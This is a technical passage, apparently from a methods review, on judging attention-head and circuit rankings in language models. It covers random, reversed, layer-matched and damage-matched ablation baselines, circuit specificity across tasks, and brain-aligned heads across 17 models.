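If a ranking beats a random order, its choice of components matters, but the direction of its scores may not. For instance, the ranking may select components that belong together, while a random draw breaks up every group. The reversed ranking could then beat the random order too. If the scores track importance, the random order should fall between the ranking and its reverse, as it does for all three models in the table.

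The reversed order is also well matched to the original. It comes from the same scores and, in Yang and colleagues' procedure, keeps full attention in the same number of heads in every layer. Since half of the heads keep full attention, the reversed selection is the other half. The original order therefore can't have performed better by favouring certain layers.

Comparing all three orders can also show where a ranking is informative. On Qwen2.5-7B, the random choice is 9.4 points below the effective-rank order but only 2.0 above the reversed one. A random half contains about half of the heads that the ranking would have kept, and on this model they helped very little. On Qwen3-8B, the random choice is almost exactly midway between the other two.

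A reversed order cannot replace random draws. It is the easiest of the baselines to beat, since even a weak ranking should do better than its opposite, and it provides only one comparison, so it yields no rank p-value. It is most useful when the ranking fails to beat it. For example, GraSP did no better than its own inverted ranking in image classifiers, which was strong evidence against its scores.

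Yang and colleagues also drew a cumulative curve for each order. They hid a passkey in texts of 32,000 tokens and restricted more and more of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. When they started with the heads of lowest effective rank, the model quickly lost the ability to find the passkey. Starting with the heads of highest effective rank had little effect, and the random order had an intermediate effect.

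### Induction, function-vector and random heads side by side

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) ablated heads chosen by a random-token ranking, by a pooled ranking and at random, all in the same models. The random-token ranking scores heads by prefix matching. The pooled ranking averages function-vector scores over 29 tasks, and the researchers tested it on 19 tasks outside that pool.

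Their main comparison uses three models, each with 36 layers of 16 heads. The first is an ordinary model. The second, a *grown* model, starts training with four layers and repeatedly duplicates a block of four until it has 36. The third, a *looped* model, passes its input through the same block of eight layers twice. The researchers replaced the outputs of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 9%, 15% or 20% of the heads (5 to 115 of 576) with average values. In the results below, each ranking leaves out the top 2% of the other.

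On the 19 few-shot tasks, ablating function-vector heads did more damage than ablating induction heads in all three models. At the larger fractions, ablating induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one.

For ordinary text, Kapl and colleagues used 10,000 educational web documents and measured how much better a model predicts tokens around position 500 than around position 50. By this measure, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads. But the measure is a difference between two losses, so it misses damage that is equal at both positions. With 9% of heads ablated, the increase in loss from removing function-vector heads came early in the text and then levelled off, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads, even for predicting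 later tokens, although the difference measure suggests otherwise.

The random controls consist of three sets of heads for the few-shot tasks and 16 for ordinary text. The lowest possible rank p-value, for a ranking that beats every random set, is therefore 1/4 = 0.25 for the few-shot tasks and 1/17 = 0.059 for text. Kapl and colleagues plot the random results as a band of one standard error around the mean. This band shows the uncertainty in the average random effect, and with 16 sets it is a quarter as wide as a band of one standard deviation. A ranking can therefore lie well outside it and still do no more damage than several of the random sets.

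### Comparing depth profiles

Rankings made without the task also have uneven depth profiles. This suggests that when a task's ranking and a task-free ranking have the same depth profile, the profile describes the network rather than the task, and the evidence about the task lies in any difference between the two rankings. This is an inference that none of the studies above states.

Suppose a task's top 20 heads include 3 in the first third of a network, 12 in the middle and 5 in the last. A uniform draw would be expected to put about 7 in each third, so the middle has more heads than chance predicts. If the task-free ranking gives 2, 13 and 5, the two profiles differ by one head, and the task has added almost nothing. If it gives 10, 6 and 4, they differ by seven heads, and the concentration in the middle needs an explanation that involves the task. Noise can also produce a difference of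 a few heads, so the researcher should check how much the task's own profile changes when the ranking is recomputed on a different sample of prompts.

The studies report these locations:

| Model | Ranking that uses task data | Ranking from random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B (64 layers) | Mainly middle layers | Prefix matching from layer 31, copying mostly from layer 41 |
| Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models | Function-vector heads, slightly deeper than induction heads | Induction heads, early to middle layers |
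| Kapl and colleagues' grown model (36 layers) | Function-vector heads, repeating at the size of the growth block | Induction heads, repeating at multiples of four layers |

The grown model supports the rule most clearly. Its strongest induction heads recur at the same position in layers that are a multiple of four apart, because training copied them there. Ten of the top twelve descend from two heads in the original four-layer model. The function-vector heads, identified with task data, repeat in a similar way, while the ordinary model has no comparable pattern. The random-token ranking shows that the spacing comes from how the network was built. Someone who saw only the function-vector ranking might conclude instead that few-shot tasks need a stage of processing every four layers.

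In OPT-66B, the rule's result depends on the reference. The important heads are mainly in the middle layers, while the random-token heads start near the middle and extend into later layers, so the two profiles differ. But Bansal and colleagues found that the important heads were concentrated in the middle layers for individual tasks as well as for the average of all 14. Most of the difference would therefore disappear if the other tasks were the reference. The middle layers may matter for in-context tasks in general, but they are not specific to any one of them.

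The comparison with random tokens has another weakness, which also affects the small shift that Yin and Steinhardt found. Both studies rank heads on the task by how they affect the answer but rank them on random tokens by where they attend, so the profiles could differ because of the scoring method alone. A fair test would apply the same score to both, for example by also calculating OPT-66B's gradient scores on random tokens.

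Rankings that take a fixed share of the heads from every layer can't be used for this comparison, because their profiles across layers are flat by design. Yang and colleagues select half of the heads in each layer. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) ablates the top 2% in each layer and compares them with the same number of random heads from that layer.

The rule could mislead when a task depends on general-purpose components. Repeating a list, for example, needs induction heads, so the ranking for that task should resemble the prefix-matching ranking, layer by layer and head by head. Ablation could still show that these heads are essential to the task. The resemblance would show only that the model also uses them elsewhere.

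Two rankings can also have the same profile but contain different heads, because a profile only shows how many heads are in each layer. For example, both rankings could have five heads in layer 12 and not share any of them. A researcher who finds matching profiles should therefore compare the heads within each layer before concluding that the task contributed nothing.

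## Circuits for six tasks: another task's ranking as the baseline

Applying one score to several tasks avoids the mismatch of methods that weakened the comparisons with random tokens. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this with circuits, the sets of components credited with particular behaviours. They identified a circuit for each of six tasks in five language models, then ablated each circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. On most tasks, ablating the task's own circuit did more damage than ablating random components. But when the circuits consisted of heads and MLP blocks, it did hardly more damage than ablating the circuits of other tasks.

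The six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic (deciding whether an expression is true or false), the easy and challenge versions of the ARC science questions, CopyColors (multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage) and indirect object identification (IOI), which uses the Mary-and-John sentences. The models are Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B.

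### From scores to circuits

Each prompt x has a corrupted partner x′, which keeps the form of the prompt but changes the right answer. For IOI, the partner swaps the two names. A component's score estimates how much the log-probability L of the right answer would change if the component's activity on x′ replaced its activity on x:

score(c) = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂L/∂a_c

Here a_c is the activity of component c. Li and Subramani used two versions of this score. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over five points on the path between the two prompts. RelP (relevance patching) changes the rules for passing the gradient back through the network.

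For each prompt, they ranked the components by the absolute value of their scores and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit included every component that made this list for at least half of the prompts. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components (208 heads and 26 MLP blocks), so each list has 24. They repeated the procedure with single MLP neurons, of which Gemma 2 2B has 239,616.

### Necessity and the specificity gap

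The first test compares the circuit with a *type-matched control*, a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. The control comes from outside the circuit. With acc for accuracy on the task,

necessity = [acc(control ablated) − acc(circuit ablated)] / acc(intact model)

A positive value means that ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating the control. The second test, the *specificity gap*, replaces the random control with the circuits of the other five tasks. If Δ(A, B) is the drop in accuracy on task A after ablation of task B's circuit, then

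gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks B

A circuit can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions in task A correctly. Ablating the control lowers accuracy to 70% and ablating A's circuit lowers it to 20%, so necessity is (70 − 20)/80, or about 0.63. Suppose also that ablating each of the other five circuits separately lowers accuracy on task A to 15%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 30%, an average drop of 59 points. A's own circuit causes a drop of 60 points, so the gap is one point. This could happen if most of the components in A's circuit belonged to all six circuits because the model needs them for everything.

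The gap always compares different circuits on the same task. Comparing the effects of one circuit on different tasks would be less reliable, because some tasks are more fragile than others. A model may lose its ability to add after almost any ablation and still answer most science questions.

### Components and neurons

These are averages over the six tasks and five models. Gaps are in percentage points, and the last column comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the researchers set components to an average value instead of zero:

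| Unit | Scoring method | Necessity | Specificity gap | Gap with average values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

With EAP-IG, component circuits and neuron circuits look about equally good against random controls, but only the neuron circuits are specific to their tasks. Similarly, Huang's five heads in GPT-2 small clearly beat random draws but did not pass the specificity test. The RelP component circuits have a somewhat larger gap only because of the two Gemma models (13.1 and 13.7 points). In the other three models, the gap is between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

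The test is harder for the two ARC tasks because each is one of the other's five comparison tasks and their circuits overlap heavily. At the neuron level, the ARC circuits share 35% to 56% of their combined members, while no other pair shares more than 19%.

Neuron circuits vary greatly in size, which complicates the comparison. By the published counts for Gemma 2 2B with EAP-IG, the CopyColors circuit has 6,874 neurons, the addition circuit 851 and the ARC Challenge circuit 173. The circuits compared with the CopyColors one average only 1,234 neurons, so the greater loss of capacity from ablating the CopyColors circuit may explain part of the gap on that task. Loss of capacity can't explain the gap on ARC Challenge, where the other tasks' circuits average 2,574 neurons. Ablating the ARC Challenge circuit reduced the model's accuracy on that task by more than half, while ablating the other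 circuits reduced it by less than a third on average.

Neuron circuits also cover less of what the model uses on any one prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, on average, only 9.4% of a prompt's top-ranked neurons belong to the task's circuit, compared with 91% to 100% of its top-ranked components. Using smaller units therefore makes the circuit more specific to a task but less consistent across prompts.

Li and Subramani found the same trade-off with a third kind of unit, the features of a sparse autoencoder. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separately trained network that re-expresses a model's activity as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own feature circuit removed 28.3% more of the task's original accuracy than ablating other tasks' feature circuits did. The difference was 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. The feature circuits were also about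 ten times smaller than the neuron circuits, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons.

### Exceptions and the floor

We can learn little about any of the circuits from the Boolean logic task. The intact models get only 57% to 88% of the expressions right, and guessing would get about 50%, so there is little accuracy above chance for ablation to remove. In Gemma 2 2B, necessity on this task is near zero for all three kinds of unit.

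Necessity is also near zero for IOI in that model, although the model gets every sentence right. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the sentences left its accuracy at 100%. But ablating the top 10% of features for each sentence separately lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name vary by sentence. A ranking averaged over prompts can therefore miss components that are essential for individual prompts.

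The circuit for addition was specific in most models when the researchers took only the top 1% of components for each prompt instead of 10%. When they took 5% or more, nearly all component circuits damaged the other tasks as much as their own. The main exceptions were the Gemma models' IOI circuits at 5% and their RelP circuits at 5% and 10%.

Large ablations can hide specificity by pushing accuracy to its minimum. An earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, used a simpler scoring method and reported that Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on addition fell 99% when addition's own circuit was ablated and an average of 99% when the other circuits were. No gap could appear, however different the circuits were. On ARC Challenge, the drops were 41% and 40%. If these are percentage points from a baseline near the 69% given in the later version, both leave the model close to the 25% expected from guessing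 among four options. Huang used log-probabilities, which can keep falling after accuracy reaches chance. The small gaps therefore show that every circuit contains components vital to all tasks, but not that the circuits matter equally to each task.

### Too few MLP blocks for a matched control

A type-matched control can run out of components to draw from, as a layer-matched control can in a layer with few heads. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 MLP blocks and no heads. A matched control needs 24 blocks from outside the circuit, but the model has only two left. On average, MLP blocks make up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in both Gemma models. The paper does not explain how the researchers drew the control in such cases.

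The published circuit sizes and compositions imply that this problem is also common in models other than Gemma. All 30 component circuits found with EAP-IG (six tasks in five models) contain more than half of their model's MLP blocks, which leaves too few outside the circuit for an exact matched control. The same is true of 15 of the 30 RelP circuits. Neuron circuits do not have this problem, because nearly all of a model's neurons lie outside them.

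The control must have been smaller than the circuit, used heads in place of the missing blocks, or included blocks from the circuit. The evidence is mixed. The May version explains a weak result for a three-block circuit by saying that the random set was fairly likely to overlap with it, which could not happen if the set came from outside the circuit. But any 24 of Gemma's 26 blocks must include at least 22 of the 24 in the addition circuit, so ablating them should do nearly the same damage as ablating the circuit. If most Gemma controls overlapped this heavily, the model's average necessity of 0.47 would be hard to explain.

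If the controls had fewer blocks than the circuits, the necessity of the EAP-IG component circuits partly reflects a difference between blocks and heads. An MLP block contains far more weights than a head, so removing any 24 blocks could severely damage the model's performance. The specificity gap does not use the random control, so this problem does not affect the main result. Researchers could get a clean random comparison by testing smaller circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit of three blocks leaves 23 others, which allows 1,771 different three-block controls.

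### Random circuits from inside or outside

The result can depend on whether the control may include members of the circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested published circuits both ways. Their circuits are sets of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit had the required number of edges.

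They drew 100 random circuits for each comparison and tested whether the published circuit would beat at least 90% of all such circuits. At their significance threshold of 0.05, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100, because a circuit only just at the 90% mark would often beat 90 of them by luck.

Four of the circuits came from trained transformers and cover IOI, induction, choosing a later year than one given in the sentence ("greater-than") and completing the documentation of a Python function ("docstring"). In all four cases, knocking out the published circuit did significantly more damage than knocking out random circuits from outside it. When the random circuits came from the whole model, the docstring circuit failed this test. Drawing from the whole model makes the test harder because the random circuits can include the published circuit's own edges. Li and Subramani's control excludes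 the circuit, so it is the easier kind.

The replacement method also mattered. Shi and colleagues normally replaced an edge's activity with its activity on an altered prompt. For both IOI and greater-than, knocking out the whole model this way changed its behaviour less than knocking out the published circuit alone. This did not happen when they replaced the activity with zeros. They conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

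They also tested how well each circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is knocked out. The IOI and greater-than circuits did significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. The circuits are clearly not random selections, although about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model. However, none of these tests uses another task, so a circuit of generally useful components could pass them all.

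### Counting component types

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, give a simple way to measure whether a ranking favours one type of component. Their *type-enrichment ratio* for type c is

r_c = (share of type c among the top-ranked) / (share of type c in the whole model)

A ratio above 1 means that the type makes up a larger share of the circuit than of the model. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks, so blocks are 4% of its components. In Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits for this model, blocks make up between 26% and 49% of the components. The addition circuit has 57 components, including all 28 blocks, so the ratio is about 12 for blocks and 0.5 for heads.

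The ratio's maximum depends on the model. In Gemma 2 2B, blocks are 11% of the components, so even a circuit made entirely of blocks has a ratio of only 9. The Llama circuit has a ratio of 12, although half of it is heads. Ratios are therefore not directly comparable between models with different proportions of heads and blocks.

Li and colleagues applied the ratio to the 400 top-ranked edges of four fine-tuned models and found that MLP blocks and the final output node were over-represented. However, they count edges in the top-ranked set but components in the whole model, so a random selection would not give a ratio of 1. In the usual graph of GPT-2 small, MLP blocks are 12 of 158 nodes (7.6%) but receive only 1,014 of 32,491 edges (3.1%), because each head receives separate edges for its query, key and value. If each edge counts towards the component that receives it, random edges would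 give MLP blocks a ratio of about 0.4, so even a ratio of 1 would mean that they were over-represented compared with a random selection.

The researchers also compared the top 400 edges with 20 random sets of 400. Corrupting the top edges lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for random edges. The top edges did more damage for every model and task, but random edges still did 54% to 84% as much. Because the random edges were drawn uniformly, the comparison does not show how much of the remaining difference comes from the types of component that the edges connect.

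### How much overlap to expect

Two circuits that favor the same type of component also overlap more by chance. Li and Subramani note that MLP-heavy circuits are bound to overlap, but the May version compares the overlaps with a uniform formula that ignores type. The layer-wise formula for chance overlap can account for type if heads and MLP blocks replace layers as the groups.

The table applies this formula to the published sizes and compositions of the EAP-IG circuits, averaged over all 15 pairs of tasks:

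| Model | Expected overlap, uniform | Expected overlap, matched by type | Observed overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.3 | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.9 | 16.3 | 30.2 |

In Gemma, the number of blocks in each circuit explains about nine-tenths of the excess over the uniform formula. Two circuits that each contain 21 or more of the 26 blocks must share most of them, however different the tasks are. In Llama, component type explains a little under half of the excess. The remaining overlap of about 14 components means the rankings for different tasks favour many of the same individual heads and blocks.

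### Reading the depth of a circuit

Li and Subramani plot the fraction of a circuit that lies at or before each depth in the network. The curve follows the diagonal if the circuit is spread evenly over the layers, rises above it if the circuit is concentrated in early layers, and stays below it if the circuit is concentrated in late layers. For example, if half of a circuit lies in the first quarter of the network, the curve is at 0.5 where the diagonal is at 0.25.

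The diagonal is the cumulative form of the flat profile expected from a uniform random draw and is a weak reference for the same reason. It also lacks a band showing how far individual random sets of the same size would deviate from it, which matters for a circuit of only 24 components.

A curve that follows the diagonal does not show that a task uses all layers equally either. The EAP-IG circuits of the Gemma models stay closest to the diagonal, with average differences of 0.15 and 0.11, compared with 0.28 to 0.31 in the Llama and Qwen models. The Gemma circuits contain nearly every MLP block, and each layer has exactly one, so their curves have to rise almost evenly.

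The curve also depends on the circuit's size. Circuits built from the top 1% of components are concentrated in earlier layers than larger circuits in every model, except for addition in the Gemma models, where the smallest circuit lies mostly in the last few layers. As circuits grow, their curves approach the diagonal. This is partly unavoidable, because a circuit containing every component would follow the diagonal exactly. A description of a circuit's depth therefore needs to include its size.

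The scoring method seems to matter even more. For the same tasks in the same models, component circuits found with EAP-IG were generally the earliest of the four kinds, and those found with RelP were the latest. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits found with the two methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits found with the same method for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP.

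The EAP-IG and RelP circuits differ partly in the types of component they contain. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for Boolean logic has 21 blocks and one head, while the RelP circuit has 7 blocks and 15 heads. These two circuits could share at most eight components, so their overlap could not exceed 0.22.

A claim that a task's circuit is located in certain layers is therefore weak if it rests on one scoring method. A researcher who finds an early circuit for addition with EAP-IG should expect early circuits for the other tasks too, and perhaps a late one for addition with RelP. The claim becomes credible if a second method places the task's circuit in the same layers and the first method places other tasks' circuits elsewhere. Addition in the Gemma models meets the second condition at the 1% size, because its circuit lies much later than those of the other tasks.

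### Reusable machinery

Li and Subramani point out that a model might learn a small set of general operations, such as finding and copying earlier text, and apply them to many tasks. This could help explain how models cope with unfamiliar tasks. If models do reuse operations this way, the shared components would be worth studying for their own sake, and a low specificity gap would reflect how the model works rather than a fault in the circuits.

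Three heads in Llama-3.2-3B belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and their attention patterns suggest that the circuits share different kinds of heads. Li and Subramani measured where each head attends from the end of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task. A head in layer 4 gives 76% of its attention to the marker that begins every text, which carries no information about the task. A head in layer 15 gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the true and false values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in IOI. The layer 15 head seems to collect the important words across tasks, although attention alone does not establish what a head does with them.

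In the May version of the paper, the researchers tried to separate the components that tasks share from those specific to one task. For each pair of tasks, they ablated the components in both circuits (the shared core) and, separately, those in only one. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the components found only in the addition circuit lowered accuracy by about 83 points on addition and 18 on other tasks. They took this as evidence that some components are specific to addition. But ablating the shared core also damaged addition (about 97%) much more than other tasks (38%), so much of the difference between 83 and 18 points may come from addition being fragile.

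The fine-tuning study by Li and colleagues provides another kind of evidence that shared components matter to both tasks. Training a model on one task usually harmed its performance on a very different one, and the harm tended to be greater when the tasks shared more top-ranked edges. When the researchers froze the shared components during training, performance on the second task improved in all nine cases, by 2% to 84%. But they do not report freezing an equal number of random components. Freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can change it, so freezing random components might have produced some of the same improvement.

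In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) made the strongest earlier case for reuse. They compared the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium with the circuit for naming an object's colour and found that 78% of the attention heads overlapped. Both tasks require the model to copy a word from the prompt, so Merullo et al. interpreted the overlap as reuse of the same steps. Li and Subramani found comparable overlap between tasks as different as addition and science questions, and suggest that such overlap may mostly reflect general-purpose components.

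They attribute the overlap in their own circuits mainly to MLP blocks, which cannot explain a figure based only on heads. But their published counts imply that different tasks share many heads as well. In Llama-3.2-3B, two circuits have about 30 components in common on average. At most 17 or 18 of these can be MLP blocks, so at least 12 must be heads, out of about 38 in each circuit. Random selection would produce about two shared heads. Tasks with little in common can therefore share a third of their heads or more. The 78% for two copying tasks is well above that, but the models and methods differ. Finding out how much of the 78% comes from copying would require measuring how many heads the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares with the circuit for a task that involves no copying.

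## Brain-aligned heads in 17 models: a ranking less damaging than random

Removing components in ranked order sometimes does less damage than removing them at random. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues tested whether the heads that most resemble human brain activity are also the ones a language model needs. They ranked the heads of 17 models in five ways and ablated them cumulatively. One ranking left the models much more accurate than random removal did, but a smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that the layers the heads are in may explain much of the difference.

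### The task and the five rankings

In the task, a model reads seven words that follow a pattern and must supply the eighth. For example, "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" has the pattern AAABAAA, so the answer is "risk". There are eight patterns, and each prompt begins with three solved examples of the same pattern in different words. The human data come from *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025), in which people completed patterns of this kind made of icons while researchers recorded their eye movements and EEG (electrical activity measured at the scalp).

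For each pattern, Pinier and colleagues averaged the EEG from 17 frontal electrodes into one waveform covering the 600 milliseconds after a participant's gaze landed on an icon. They calculated how much the waveforms differed for each of the 28 pairs of patterns, did the same for each head's outputs, and correlated the two lists to get the head's brain score. With only 28 pairs, unrelated lists would often correlate at around 0.2 or -0.2, so some of the thousands of heads in a large model will score well by luck.

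The five rankings order heads by these scores:

- **Function-vector:** how far the head restores the right answer on a prompt with a scrambled pattern, a version of Yin and Steinhardt's score.
- **Concept:** how consistently the head gives similar outputs for the same pattern, whether the items are English words, German words or symbols, and with or without answer options.
- **Brain:** the correlation with the EEG.
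- **Repetition:** how closely the head's attention matches a template that favours repeated symbols.
- **Novelty:** how closely its attention matches a template that favours the symbol that appears only once.

The two templates come from the 20 heads with the highest brain scores in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. Seven of the 20 attended mostly to repeated symbols and nine to the odd one out. Pinier and colleagues averaged the attention within each group to make the templates, then applied the same two to every model.

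Novelty heads are common. On average, 46.7% of a model's heads correlate with the novelty template at 0.5 or above, compared with 17.5% for the repetition template. In Llama-3.1-70B, the two scores correlated at −0.83, so the novelty ranking is roughly the repetition ranking reversed. If heads with high repetition scores matter more than average, removing novelty heads first will tend to do less damage than random removal because it leaves the repetition heads until last. The results for the two rankings are therefore not independent.

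### Seventeen models against five random orders

The researchers set heads to zero before the attention block mixed their outputs, which avoids the error that Huang found in existing code. They tested 200 multiple-choice prompts and counted an answer as correct only if the right word was the model's top prediction from its whole vocabulary, so a damaged model can score below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the top 125 function-vector heads (2.4% of the total) lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, and removing 800 lowered it to zero. A model that scores zero is no longer selecting among the options at random, so part of the loss may come from answering in the wrong form rather than missing the pattern.

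The baseline consists of five uniform random orders for each model, nested rather than drawn afresh at each size. Pinier and colleagues subtracted the average accuracy of the five random orders from the accuracy of each ranking, then averaged the differences over the 17 models:

| Ranking | Accuracy compared with random removal | Share of heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector | 42.6 points lower | 12.5% |
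| Concept | 20.7 points lower | 19.5% |
| Brain | 12.8 points lower | 24.5% |
| Repetition | 11.2 points lower | 15.5% |
| Novelty | about 14 points higher | 30% |

The first four rows give the widest gap on each average curve, which makes those rankings look slightly better than they are. Some values are also interpolated between measurements. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, the researchers tested removing 1,250 heads (24.4%) and 2,000 heads (39.1%) but nothing in between, so the value at 30% is a linear interpolation. Averages over the first 30% of heads removed are less sensitive to both problems. By this measure, the function-vector and concept rankings did more damage than random removal in all 17 models, and the brain ranking did so in 15.

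The 17 models provide less independent evidence than 17 unrelated models would. Many are differently trained versions of the same model, so they cover only eight combinations of family and size. Their random orders may also be related, because the researchers generated them from a fixed seed. If the researchers restarted from this seed for each model, all models with the same number of heads received the same five orders, and averaging over those models would not remove the effect of an unlucky order.

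Differences in which layers the heads occupy probably do not explain why function-vector heads matter more than concept heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared the two kinds of heads on tasks such as finding antonyms. In four Llama and Qwen models, the scores used to identify each kind had similar profiles across layers, but the two top-20 lists never shared more than four heads. If the same holds for the pattern task, each ranking is a rough layer-matched control for the other.

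The brain ranking is a poor guide to which heads matter most for a model's performance. Brain scores had almost no correlation with function-vector scores (0.017 on average, and never above 0.077). The damage from removing brain-aligned heads may come partly from the repetition heads among them, but these are only slightly over-represented, at 22.6% of the top 20 (about 4.5 heads, compared with 3.5 expected by chance).

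### Why a curve can lie above the random one

Removing heads at random does damage because a random 30% of heads contains about 30% of the vital ones. Any order that avoids vital heads will therefore do less damage than random removal. The ranking may avoid them because of what it measures or because of the layers it favours.

Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, 100 of which are vital, and all the vital ones are in the first half of its layers. Removing 300 heads at random removes about 30 vital ones. A ranking whose first 300 heads all come from the second half removes none, whatever it is based on. Random heads from the same layers would also include none, so a layer-matched comparison would show no difference. But if the ranking's first 300 heads came from the first half and still included no vital ones, the ranking would be informative. A layer-matched draw would remove about 60 vital heads,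 so the ranking's advantage would be larger than the uniform baseline suggests.

*Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) shows how much the choice of layers matters. The researchers removed sets of 20 heads from two models and measured the drop on three benchmarks, giving six results per set. Random heads from early layers lowered scores by 3.0 on average, and random heads from late layers by 0.9. The top-ranked late heads lowered them by 4.2. These heads did more damage than the random late heads in all six results, but less than the random early heads in two. An analyst who compared late heads with early ones could therefore conclude that a useful ranking was worse than chance.

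A single layer can have the same effect. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* also studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, in which 6 of the 24 layers use ordinary attention and the rest use a variant that needs less compute. Removing the six attention layers raised perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, from 7.6 to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to an average of 41,154 over five draws. Nearly all of that average comes from one draw that included the first layer and reached 204,370, which makes the attention layers look far less important than random ones. The other four draws averaged 350, below the 625 for the attention layers.

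The first layer is not one of the six attention layers, so the targeted removal could not include it. Removing the attention layers did more damage than random removals that also left the first layer in place. The paper attributes the high variance to the first layer and advises caution, but it still describes targeted removal as potentially less damaging than random removal.

A single head can also dominate a random baseline. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a small test on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which researchers ablated three random early heads one at a time and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ablating one head lowered accuracy by 45.4 points, ablating another lowered it by 1.2, and ablating the third raised it by 1.8. The researchers draw no conclusion from only three heads. But if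 a few heads as important as the first are concentrated in certain layers, a large uniform random sample will usually include some of them, and a ranking that favours other layers will look harmless by comparison.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked people and language models everyday questions, such as whether soup on a table gets warmer when someone turns on the stove, and measured how closely the models' results followed human accuracy. In Gemma 4 12B, ablating heads that respond to abstract relations also weakened this match less than ablating random heads, while ablating heads that respond to the particular objects in a question weakened it more. The abstract heads tend to be in later layers than the object-sensitive ones, so their small effect could come from their position rather than from what they respond to. The random heads came from the rest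 of the model, with five selections at each size, and comparing against them does not separate these two explanations.

### A test in the same layers

Pinier and colleagues ran an experiment on Llama-3.1-70B that helps to separate them, although they designed it for another purpose. Repetition heads tend to have high concept scores and lie in similar layers to concept heads, so the researchers tested whether repetition heads supply the model's representation of the abstract pattern. They ablated the 130 heads with the highest repetition scores, in layers 16 to 35 of the model's 80, and compared the effect with two controls.

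One control was a set of 130 novelty heads chosen to match the layers of the repetition heads. The other was a *damage-matched* random control, which is meant to match the tested set in harm rather than in number of heads. The researchers drew random heads in the same layer proportions and adjusted the size of the set until its average effect on the log-probability of the right answer roughly matched that of the repetition heads. This took only 25 heads, and they drew five such sets.

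| Heads ablated | Number | Accuracy lost | Loss per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest repetition scores | 130 | 5.5 points | 0.04 |
| Novelty heads from matching layers | 130 | 15 points | 0.12 |
| Random heads in the same layer proportions | 25 | 3.8 points (range 0 to 8.5) | 0.15 |

On the researchers' own question, the experiment showed fairly clearly that the repetition heads contribute to accuracy but aren't necessary for later concept heads to represent the pattern. Whichever set of heads the researchers removed, a classifier could still identify the pattern from the concept heads' outputs every time. Removing the repetition heads slightly raised a measure of how consistently the concept heads represent the pattern, from 0.401 to 0.427. Removing the random sets lowered it by 0.017, and removing the novelty heads lowered it by 0.060.

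The accuracy figures also bear on the 17-model comparison, although Pinier and colleagues do not draw the following inference from them. Against uniform random orders, repetition heads looked more important than random heads and novelty heads less important. But in matched layers, the novelty heads did almost three times as much damage as the repetition heads. The random heads did more damage per head than either. If their effect grew in proportion to their number, 130 of them would lower accuracy by about 20 points, compared with 5.5 for the repetition heads.

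The repetition and novelty heads therefore switch order, and the repetition heads no longer look more important than random ones. Removing them did more damage than removing uniformly drawn heads, perhaps because they are in layers where removing heads does more harm, even though they matter less than most of their neighbours. Removing the novelty heads still seems to do slightly less damage than removing random heads (15 points against about 20), but that gap depends on a rough extrapolation.

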